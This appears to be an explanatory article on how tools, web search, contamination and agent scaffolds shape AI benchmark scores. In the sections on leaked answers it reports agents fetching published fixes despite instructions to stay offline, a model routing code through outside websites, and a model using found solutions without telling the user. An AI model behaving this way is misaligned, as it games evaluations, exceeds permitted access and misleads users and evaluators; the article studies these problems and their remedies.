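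*LiveBrowseComp* tested how agents handle bad search results by removing every document that supported a correct answer and leaving only irrelevant or misleading ones. Six models averaged 26.1% pass@4 without any tools and 6.2% with the altered search. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%. The paper concludes that agents use search mainly to confirm what they already suspect, and that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when the search turned up nothing. Some of the drop may instead come from agents declining to give a guess they found no support for, which scores zero here but could be what a user would want.

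### The same model with and without tools

A search tool turns the technetium question into a test of finding the half-life and judging whether the source is reliable. With a code tool, the model no longer has to multiply, but it still has to know that the sample halves every six hours and set up the calculation. A tool should raise scores most on items whose difficulty lies mainly in the part it takes over.

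Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert questions, written so that a quick web search won't answer them. In Chartography, models read values from 100 specialised charts, and ArXivMath takes its problems from recent mathematics papers. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Benchmark | Without tools | With tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | HLE | 60.9 | 65.0 | Search, page fetching, code |
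| Claude Opus 5 | HLE | 56.6 | 63.6 | Search, page fetching, code |
| GPT-5.5 | HLE | 41.4 | 52.2 | Not listed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | HLE | 42.7 | 60.0 | Not listed |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Chartography | 42.6 | 86.2 | Code, image cropping |
| Claude Opus 5 | Chartography | 29.6 | 83.0 | Code, image cropping |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | ArXivMath | 91.3 | 93.9 | Not listed |

The Claude figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. The GPT-5.5 figures are OpenAI's, which R&D World (2026) compiled, and the DeepSeek figures are DeepSeek's own, from LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. Fable 5.1, which Fable 5.2 has since replaced, ran at maximum effort. On HLE, Anthropic limited it to a million tokens per question, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers.

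Tools doubled Fable 5.1's score on Chartography but added only about four points on HLE. With tools, the model can enlarge part of a chart and measure it with a program instead of judging it by eye, so the two Chartography scores measure rather different skills. Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 on Chartography also shrinks from 13 points to 3 when both have tools. On HLE, the models had search and code together, so the scores can't show how much each contributed.

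Comparisons between developers are less reliable. DeepSeek's model trails Opus 5 by 14 points without tools and by less than 4 with them. Search may have supplied knowledge that DeepSeek's model lacked, but DeepSeek may also have used different tools or done less to keep the model from finding leaked answers.

Even within one company, the label "with tools" can refer to different setups. According to a benchmark summary titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic let the earlier Claude Mythos Preview use up to three million tokens on the version with tools, while software condensed its context. It scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Fable 5.1 beats it by 4.1 points without tools but by only 0.3 with them, and Mythos Preview's larger token allowance could partly explain why the lead is smaller with tools.

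### Answers on the web

Many benchmarks are public, so an agent that searches for an answer may find the test question itself. Dataset sites such as Hugging Face host the original files, and exam-preparation sites, forums and research papers reprint individual questions. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) calls this search-time contamination, to distinguish it from answers that a model saw in training. The search agents it tested found the dataset, with answers, on Hugging Face for about 3% of questions from HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions, by about 15% according to Briefly's *Search-capable AI agents may cheat on benchmark tests*. That would lower the score on a whole benchmark by less than half a point.

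Wang and colleagues looked for leaks on all kinds of websites by running Tongyi DeepResearch, an openly available agent, on six sets of medical questions. They distinguished three kinds of leak: a link to a site likely to hold the benchmark, a page with the question's text or source, and a page with both the question and its answer. The agent found answers to about 1% of questions on MedXpertQA, a recent benchmark, but to 24% on MedMCQA, an older one whose questions many websites have copied.

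Agents use the leaked answers they find. On MedMCQA, the agent's provisional answer was right 19% of the time at the step where it found a leaked answer and 79% at the next step. Part of that jump is an artefact, because a step with no provisional answer counted as wrong. Its final answers were right on about 95% of the questions with leaked answers and about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally hard, the leaks accounted for about 2.4 points of its 87.3% score. Web access raised that score by 15 points, so most of the gain probably came from ordinary research, although the detection method misses some leaks.

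Their headline figure, that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%, seems to overstate the effect of leaked answers. It concerns 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE, and seems to be the gap between the agent's score on all of them (24.8%) and its score on those where it saw no suspicious link (20.8%). The agent found answers to only three of the questions, which could have added two points at most. Suspicious links are also a poor sign of cheating. On two of the six benchmarks, the agent did worse on the questions where such links appeared, perhaps because hard questions lead to longer searches.

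Frequent exposure to leaked answers doesn't necessarily raise a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a medical licensing test. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much. On a harder benchmark, the same exposure could have raised the score far more.

Coding benchmarks built from real software projects are especially vulnerable to web search, because the official fix is usually public. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared scaffolds on one such benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. In early runs, which relied on the prompt alone to keep agents offline, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix from GitHub in 312 of 439 trials, and Claude models did so in 4 of 445. Of the DeepSeek and Qwen trials that fetched the fix, 96% passed, compared with 71%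 of those that never used the network. The trials weren't randomly assigned, so the gap is only a rough guide to the effect of fetching the fix. Liu and Han discarded all these results and cut off network access.

### Keeping answers out, and what it costs

Each remedy lets some leaks through, and most make the test less like ordinary use.

| Remedy | What can still leak | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
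| Block known sites | Copies on sites not yet on the list | Useful pages on those sites disappear too |
| Review transcripts | Cases the reviewer misses | None during the run |
| Search an offline library | Answers left in the library | No current pages and far fewer sources |
| Cut off the network | Answers in the task's own files | No documentation or forums |
| Keep the items private | Items that escape through use | Little, but outsiders can't inspect the test |
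| Write new items | Items that spread online later | Questions must depend on recent facts |

Blocking sites is the simplest remedy, but Epoch AI points out that the blocklist needs constant upkeep. Anthropic's blocklist for HLE has about 70 entries, including copies of Hugging Face, web archives, a translation service and individual social media posts. An honest researcher might well want to use some of these. Anthropic also lets the model open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. It added this rule after finding that a model with an unrestricted tool could run its own code through outside websites.

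Anthropic combines the list with transcript review. Another Claude model reads every HLE transcript and flags those in which the agent seems to have retrieved an answer, and Anthropic marks confirmed cases wrong. This may slightly understate ability, since the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. Missed cases can have little effect on the score. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's HLE score from 53.1% to 53.0% after better detection flagged three more. But reviewers need the full record of searches and pages, which commercial research products often don't provide. The final answer is a poor substitute because it may not disclose that the model found the solution. In coding tasks whose files already contained the solution, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time.

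An offline library gives every agent the same documents and lets researchers remove some of them, as in the *LiveBrowseComp* experiment. But it can't test how an agent copes with broken pages, a changing search engine or the size of the web. To cut the network completely, Liu and Han had to drop eight tasks whose grading needed a public web service and install in advance a search program that one scaffold normally downloads. Even then, an agent may find the answer locally, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it read official fixes in project histories.

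Testers can let agents use the live web if the questions are new. *LiveBrowseComp* has 335 questions, each based on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the ranking of models changed. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that people needed similar effort on both benchmarks, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the whole drop. But the benchmark excludes widely reported events and any question that one of three annotators could solve within 30 minutes, so it isn't representative of everyday searches. Questions also stop being new as models are trained on more recent data. The ArXivMath problems came from papers posted in June 2026, the same month Mythos 5.1's training data ends, and Anthropic could not rule out an overlap.

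### When to cite a score with tools

A score with tools is the right one to cite for a system that will have similar tools, as long as the evaluator has checked for leaked answers. An assistant that will run on a closed network is better judged by its score without tools. An agent that fetches the published fix has done its job for programmers who want to repair a known bug, but its success is poor evidence that it could repair a bug nobody has fixed yet.

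Claims about a model's knowledge should rest on a test without search, such as AA-Omniscience. That test also subtracts wrong answers from right ones to discourage guessing.

Judging how well a model searches requires its scores both with and without tools. On BrowseComp, with four attempts per question, MiniMax M2.5 solved 73.0% with tools and 44.5% without, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 69.8% with tools and 20.4% without. Tools added 49 points for DeepSeek and 29 for MiniMax, so DeepSeek's result is stronger evidence that a model can find information it doesn't already know.

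## How an agent's scaffold works and how agents fail

A model with a search tool may need only one or two requests before it answers, but a coding agent can call its model more than a hundred times on one task. The scaffold determines what text the model receives for each call.

### One repair task, step by step

Suppose a project's function for sorting version numbers wrongly puts 1.10 before 1.9 because it compares them as text. An agent receives a bug report and a copy of the project, and must change the code so that it passes tests the agent can't see. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer describes the loop that Codex, the company's coding agent, uses for such a job. Other coding agents use much the same loop.

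| Step | In the example | The scaffold decides | The model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the context | The model receives instructions, tool descriptions and the fault report | What text to include, and in what order | Nothing yet |
| Choose an action | The model asks to search for the sorting function | Which tools exist and what form a request must take | Which tool to use and with what input |
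| Run it | The search runs on the copy of the project | Whether to allow the command and how long it may take | Nothing |
| Return the output | The matching lines join the context | How much of the output to keep | What to make of it at the next step |
| Shorten the history | A short note replaces old search results | When to shorten and what to remove | The wording, if the model writes a summary |
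| Retry | The edited code fails a test | Whether to interrupt repeated failures | Whether to correct the edit or try something else |
| Stop | The model writes that sorting now works | The limits on steps, tokens and time | When the work is finished |

The context grows with each action, but every model can handle only a limited number of tokens in one call, counting both input and output. This limit is called the context window. When the context in Codex passes a set length, the software replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

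Scaffolds can have specific rules. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built one that cuts each tool output to 24,000 characters and returns error messages as ordinary output so that the model can correct itself. It adds a reminder to change approach after five identical calls in a row and ends the run after eight identical failing calls.

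The basic loop doesn't check whether the repair is correct. In Codex, a turn ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool request. If the model changes the wrong function and reports success, the run still ends, and the grader tests the files as the model left them.

### Minimal scaffolds and full products

The scaffold mini-SWE-agent gives the model a single tool, a command line, and about 800 tokens of instructions. It trims long outputs but never shortens the history, so a run stops when the history outgrows the context window. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, has separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, and it compacts the history automatically. Liu and Han found that Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions add about 16,600 tokens to every model call.

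On a command line, the model would repair the sorting function by writing a command that changes the file. With a typed editing tool, it would fill in fixed fields for the file's location, the old text and the new text. The typed tools in Fan and colleagues' scaffold also block edits to any file the model hasn't read, and check Python code for errors after each edit.

Fan and colleagues compared these tools with a command line alone on SWE-bench Verified. The small Nemotron-3 30B solved 25.2% of tasks with the typed tools and 10.2% without them. The larger Nemotron-3 550B solved 65.8% with them and 69.4% without, at about half the cost. The small model often requested tools that the command-line version didn't have. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line runs ended after such a request, so its low score there partly reflects unfamiliarity with the interface.

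METR, which estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, mostly uses two general-purpose scaffolds. ReAct is the basic agent loop with little added. Before every action, Triframe makes one model call for strategic advice, several parallel calls to propose actions, and further calls to rate the proposals. It then runs only the highest-rated action. For the sorting fault, one call might propose an immediate edit and another might propose running the existing tests first. Raters can reject a bad proposal before it does harm, but each action requires several model calls. Claude Code's main loop is simple, like ReAct's, but the model can start subagents, which are separate model runs that search the code or plan the next steps.

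Other scaffolds leave the model much less control. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested a version of Agentless that takes the model through fixed stages of locating the fault and writing a patch. The model never chooses a command, and the median run used four model calls. In the four scaffolds where the model directed the work, the median ranged from 23 to 169 calls, depending on the pairing of model and scaffold. A good score in Agentless is therefore little evidence that a model can decide when to run a test or abandon an approach. Most scaffolds don't fit into one category. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 coding agents and found that they mix several kinds of loop.

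### When the history fills the context window

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, August 2026) compares two ways for a scaffold to handle its history. The small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified under two configurations of one scaffold. In the first, the model received the whole history, and the run stopped when the context window was full. In the second, the scaffold shortened old tool outputs once the context reached half the window. It kept the four newest outputs whole and reduced the others to their beginning and end, cutting the oldest ones most. In one run, it cut an output from 26,684 characters to 512.

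| Context window (tokens) | Tasks solved with full history | Tasks solved with shortened history |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

The two configurations differed mainly in how they handled history, but the second also responded to repeated failures and prevented a few common problems with commands. The experiment can't separate these effects. Each task ran only once per configuration, but with the smallest window, 34 tasks succeeded only in the second configuration and 5 only in the first, which is very unlikely to be chance.

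Shortening seems to have helped mainly by letting the agent keep working. With the smallest window, the second configuration made about twice as many model calls as the first. With the largest window, fewer than 1% of runs filled it, so shortening could have helped very few runs.

Fan and colleagues tested this explanation more directly by changing only how the scaffold handled the history. On average across four models on SWE-bench Verified, managing the history added 35.7 percentage points to the score with a window of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. As the window grew, the share of unmanaged runs that overflowed it fell from 78.7% to 8.7%. If the whole gain came from those runs, managing the history turned about 45% of them into successes at the narrowest window and 31% at the widest. The gain therefore shrank mostly because fewer runs overflowed.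 It could be large again on longer tasks that fill even a wide window.

A narrow context window can also reverse a ranking. At 32,000 tokens with no history management, Nemotron-3 550B solved 6.4% of the tasks and the 30B version solved 9.4%. With history management, the larger model solved 51% to 58%, depending on the method, and the smaller one solved 21% to 24%. The scores without history management are very weak evidence of which model is better at repairing software.

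Shortening can also remove something the model needs later. Fan and colleagues stored the removed outputs and gave the models a tool to retrieve them. The models never used the tool in more than half of the settings that offered it, and it did not improve accuracy. The removed text may rarely have mattered, or the models may have failed to recognise when they needed it.

### Failures over a long run

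Some agent failures have no counterpart in a test that asks for a single answer. METR found several in transcripts of GPT-5 running in Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 running in Claude Code. GPT-5 often finished with a short report that offered further help, such as committing its changes to the project's history. That offer would be polite in conversation, but an automated test has no user to accept it, so any necessary work the model offers to do later remains undone.

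In one run, Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it instead of going back. In another task, the agent could query a function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 used most of its queries in a script that didn't print the results, so it got no information from them. Asking the model how to investigate an unknown function would probably not have revealed this mistake.

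These observations show what can go wrong but not how often. They also don't show that Codex and Claude Code perform badly overall, since METR found no significant difference between them and its own scaffolds. Both products usually have a user who checks on the work, which may explain why some of their behavior is poorly suited to an unattended test.

Stopping too early is easier to count. Without a planning tool, Nemotron-3 30B ended 68.6% of its SWE-bench Verified runs without editing a file. Fan and colleagues gave it a tool for writing a plan, and the scaffold added that plan to the context at every later step. The share of runs without an edit fell to 27.8%, and the success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. Nemotron-3 550B rarely stopped early in either setup, and planning cut its cost by about 30% but lowered its success rate by two points. A written plan can thus keep a weak model from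 stopping early, but the Opus example suggests that it can also make a model persist with a wrong approach.

A run can also end because it reaches a limit on response length, context, time or the machine's memory. The scaffold affects what happens after a response is cut off. When Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in the open-source scaffold OpenCode, 34 runs ended because a response reached the maximum length, and all but one failed. In Claude Code, responses were cut off this way in 52 runs, but the scaffold prompted the model to continue. Reaching a limit doesn't always explain a failure. In mini-SWE-agent, the same model overflowed its context window on 11 of 45 hard tasks, but it also failed most of those 11 in the other two scaffolds.

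Zhao and colleagues classified 1,100 failed runs into five types. The runs came from three fairly small models in six scaffolds. The examples here apply those types to the invented sorting fault.

| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling, repeating actions or exhausting the budget | 35.1% | The agent keeps searching for the same function |
| Wrong or incomplete repair | 32.9% | The agent fixes 1.10 but not 1.10.2 |
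| Inadequate checking | 12.8% | The agent reports success without testing 1.10 |
| Changing the wrong files | 11.7% | The agent edits the code that displays versions |
| Breakdown between model and scaffold | 7.5% | The scaffold can't carry out the edit request |

The shares are approximate. Two Claude models labelled the failures and agreed on 784 of them, and one of those models then reviewed the rest again to settle their labels. The scaffolds also had different limits, which could affect how many runs exhausted their budget.

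How agents failed depended strongly on the pairing of model and scaffold. Stalling, repetition and exhausted budgets accounted for 95% of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in the scaffold SWE-agent, but only 32% in another scaffold, OpenHands. In SWE-agent, they accounted for 25% of the failures of another model, Devstral-Small. An evaluator who saw Qwen3-Coder-Next only in SWE-agent might conclude that the model tends to get stuck, when its combination with that scaffold was a large part of the problem.

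### Models trained in one scaffold

Developers often train agents on records of successful runs. These records contain repairs, but also the tool names, request formats and workflow of the scaffold that produced them. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tests how well such training carries over. One model it tested, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, was trained on records from OpenHands. The table compares its scores on SWE-bench Verified with those of the model it started from.

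| Scaffold | Before agent training | After agent training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 25.2% | 49.7% | 24.5 |
| Claude Code | 26.8% | 46.0% | 19.2 |
| OpenCode | 27.6% | 35.8% | 8.2 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 14.0% | 20.4% | 6.4 |

The trained model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. It still beat its starting model in every scaffold, so some of what it learned carried over, but the OpenHands score greatly overstates the gain for mini-SWE-agent users.

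Thangarajah and colleagues report that "base" models, meaning those not trained on agent records, vary far less between scaffolds than trained models do. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 28 to 44 points for the four trained models, and 14 and 21 points for the two base models, one of which was already instruction-tuned. But the base models had lower scores to begin with, so comparing gaps in points makes them look more stable than they were. Qwen3-32B fell from 29% in OpenHands to 8% in mini-SWE-agent, losing almost three-quarters of its score, while Nebius's model lost about three-fifths.

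The largest gap came from an incompatible format. SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B scored 52.6% in OpenHands but 8.4% in OpenCode, which couldn't parse most of its tool requests. Its base model scored 18.4% in OpenCode. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute much of the remaining dependence on the scaffold to different planning conventions. But the scaffolds also differed in their tools and how they handled history, so the cause is still uncertain.

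Training a model for one scaffold can reduce its score outside that scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-agent records. On a task that required writing parts of a program, the model's score without the scaffold fell from 52.9 before this training to 5.9 after it, while its score in the scaffold rose from 0 to 24.5. The 32-billion-parameter version kept its ability to work without the scaffold.

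*CoTrace* (2026) shows how a change of scaffold can hide what training achieved. In a minimal scaffold, one model solved 34.7% of tasks before fine-tuning and 24.7% afterwards. In the scaffold developed alongside it, the fine-tuned model solved 35.0%, and the number of runs that ended without a patch fell from 155 to 64. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from the mismatch between the fine-tuned model and the minimal scaffold.

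Training a model in several scaffolds may help it work across them, but is not always enough. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) recommends varying the form of tool requests and the layout of the history, since a model can come to depend on either. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model performs well across scaffolds and credits varied training data. But Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1, which was also trained on several formats, scored 50.5% in OpenHands and only 15.6% in mini-SWE-agent.

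If a company trains a model inside its own scaffold, a score from that scaffold may be a good guide for the product's users but too optimistic for people who use the model elsewhere. A neutral scaffold may understate what the model can do. However, Liu and Han found little sign that two recent models did better in their own companies' scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 in DeepSeek's own scaffold and 19 to 23 in the other three. A modest advantage could easily go undetected with 45 tasks, and the companies may have trained these models in many scaffolds.

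Evaluators can check whether a model's score depends on the scaffold by running the model in its maker's scaffold and in at least one substantially different one. They should count unreadable tool requests separately from incorrect repairs, because a small change to the format may fix the requests without any improvement in the model.

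## How much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

The same model often gets different scores in different scaffolds. Researchers disagree about how large that gap usually is compared with the gap between two models, and about how much of it is chance.

### The case for large scaffold effects

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the model, provided the models are of similar strength. They split the variance of benchmark scores, a measure of how widely the scores spread, into three parts:

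Var(scores) = Var(model means) + Var(scaffold means) + interaction.

A model's mean is its average score over all scaffolds, and a scaffold's mean is the average score of all models using it. The interaction is the part of a score that these two means don't account for, for example when a scaffold helps one model and hurts another.

To measure these parts, Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds of their own on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold never shortened the history or retried a failed tool call. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked every step and could return to an earlier state. All figures in the table are percentages.

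| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Mean scores differ by 10 points between scaffolds and by less than 2 between models. By the formula, the scaffold accounts for 88% of the variance in this table, the model for 3% and their interaction for 9%.

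These shares depend heavily on which models and scaffolds were compared. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a public leaderboard, and they deliberately left basic features out of the minimal scaffold. Both choices raise the scaffold's share, and they don't claim the result is universal. They also report that switching scaffolds reversed which of two models scored higher in six of nine comparisons. But three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one extra success in 200 attempts.

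They argue on theoretical grounds that a model receives only what the scaffold puts in its context, so recovery from errors over a long run depends on the scaffold no matter how capable the model is. This explains how a scaffold can have a large effect, but it doesn't establish how much the scaffolds people actually use differ from one another.

### Where the largest gaps come from

Zhang and colleagues use public leaderboards to compare the effects of model and scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, while six leading models differed by only 4.9 points in SEAL. They took these figures from a leaderboard page by the vendor Morph. They acknowledge that such results are observational, because different teams built the scaffolds, which differ in many ways at once.

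The largest gaps come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests many agents with shared software. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%, and o4-mini's two scores differed by nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap is 17 tasks, far more than chance would produce.

According to the project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), the two scaffolds were SWE-agent, which has a command interface built for editing code, and a generalist scaffold that used the same tools and prompts on every benchmark. SWE-agent did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on these tasks. The gaps are therefore good evidence that a specialised scaffold beats a general one at code repair, but weak evidence about the choice between two good coding scaffolds. Sonnet 4.5 is not among the paper's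 nine models, so its figures presumably come from a later update of the leaderboard.

A scaffold can also score badly because of how an evaluator connected it to the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that one web benchmark's instructions were to return an empty answer when the information couldn't be found, while the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as failed. When a model abstained, its explanation was sometimes graded as an answer.

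Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, measured a much larger effect of this kind. They ran the general-purpose scaffold OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 repair tasks, using two different adapters (an adapter is the software that links a scaffold to a benchmark). With the bare adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text listing the lines to add and remove. One wrong line number can make a patch unusable. The grader couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches, and the agent scored 19.3%. With the full adapter, the model edited the files directly and the benchmark's software produced the patch, which raised the score to 71.2%. (An earlier version of the paper gave 19.1% and 73.4%.) About 62% of the patches that applied with the bare adapter were correct, so most of the 52-point gap came from the patch format.

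Zheng and colleagues then compared several scaffolds, all with full adapters, and ran every combination three times. The table leaves out a seventh scaffold, which a program had tuned on the test tasks.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
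| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The scaffold makes a difference of 24 points for Qwen and 10 for each of the other models. Yet by the variance formula, the model accounts for 75% of the variation, the scaffold for 19% and their interaction for 6%, almost the reverse of the split in Zhang and colleagues' table. The main reason is that these models were much further apart, with mean scores from 55% to 78%. The split also depends on the choice of scaffolds, and without GenericAgent the scaffold's share falls from 19% to 6%.

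### Swapping the scaffold and rerunning the same one

Even an unchanged agent gets different scores from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, and the gap between its best and worst runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the setup. Two equally good scaffolds can therefore differ by several points if each is run only once.

Liu and Han, who cite that experiment, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode in their October 2026 study, and repeated some of each model's runs as a control. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the differences between scaffolds on that set, in percentage points. A positive number means the scaffold named first did better.

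| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 | +2.9 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 | +7.9 | +9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | +1.6 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |

In eight of the twelve comparisons, the whole 90% confidence interval lies within 5 points of zero, so a larger difference is unlikely. The other four all pair OpenCode with a Qwen model. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent have very different designs, but their scores averaged over the four models differed by only 0.2 points (interval −0.9 to +1.2).

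In one exception, OpenCode did worst with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because of the cut-off responses described earlier. In another, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, over two runs on a separate set of 45 hard tasks. On the larger set, OpenCode's lead with the same model was under 2 points. An evaluator who tested only one of these combinations could have concluded that OpenCode was much better or much worse than other scaffolds.

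Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed between success and failure. On the 45 hard tasks, a typical scaffold swap changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did a typical rerun. Replacing the model changed 26%. They also found no sign that a scaffold was reliably better at particular tasks. When only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of two runs, it was the same scaffold both times in 5 cases and a different one in 7.

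A comparison of scaffolds based on a single run can be misleading. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. With both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

The number of tasks limits how small a difference a comparison of scaffolds can detect. Two runs on 45 tasks typically differ on about six. If the scaffolds are equally good, each of those tasks is as likely to favour one as the other, so the probability that all six favour the same scaffold is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, which is only just significant at the usual 5% level. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a difference of about 13 points only half the time. With 445 tasks, it detects a difference of about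 5 points four times in five. Many published gains from better scaffolds are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than 5.

*Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that Liu and Han discuss, also suggests that the model matters more than the scaffold. Scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold. Most of those results are from single runs, so part of the 4.9-point difference could be due to chance.

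### A vendor's own scaffold against a neutral one

Companies that sell models tune their own scaffolds to them, but *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) found that these scaffolds had no advantage on average over deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many companies. The study used 80 private tasks, which reduces the risk that the models had seen the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% intervals for the differences (company scaffold minus deepagents) run from −10.0 to +7.5 points for Claude and from −4.4 to +6.9 for GPT-5.5, so the study can't rule out a moderate advantage.

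The average for Opus 4.8 hides a possible split. Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on 61 tasks in software projects and 23.7 points ahead on 19 programming-contest problems, which combine to

(61/80) × (−9.0) + (19/80) × 23.7 ≈ −1.25 points.

Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results and treats it as a hypothesis for a new study to test. With GPT-5.5, both scaffolds solved every contest problem. The 80 tasks also aren't a random sample, because Arjmandi deliberately included all 24 tasks on which the two vendors' systems had disagreed in a trial run.

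The result for Opus also depends on how the grader treats unfinished runs. Arjmandi stopped each run after 20 minutes and graded the code it had produced. Opus reached the limit in 32 of its 160 runs in deepagents but only once in Anthropic's scaffold, and 11 of those 32 runs had already produced a correct repair. Counting those 11 runs as failures would have cut the deepagents score to about 43% and given Anthropic's scaffold a lead of nearly 6 points.

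METR found no significant difference between its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and the vendors' products. It compared them by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an agent completes about half the time. It paired each product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better in preliminary measurements, which was ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget, in case it needed more, barely changed the estimate.

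### Similar scores at different costs

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different amounts of computation. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds, once on each of 50 terminal tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds, and only the largest gap approached significance. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, however, the OpenCode scaffold used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly forty times the 28,000 used by Goose.

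The fortyfold figure is probably too high. Goose's total is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for a scaffold that keeps resending its growing history to the model. Its count may leave out some of that repeated input, and Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. Liu and Han priced each run from its own token records and found smaller gaps. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

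### Splitting ability into model, scaffold and pair

Controlled experiments cover only a few combinations of model and scaffold. Public leaderboards cover many more, but their data are untidy because teams choose which combinations to submit. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analysed these leaderboards with item response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates test takers' ability and the difficulty of test items.

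The analysis starts with a formula for the probability that an agent of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b*:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *θ*)).

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is a unit stronger succeeds 73% of the time. Bulut then writes the agent's ability as a sum,

*θ* = *μ* + *γ* + *δ*,

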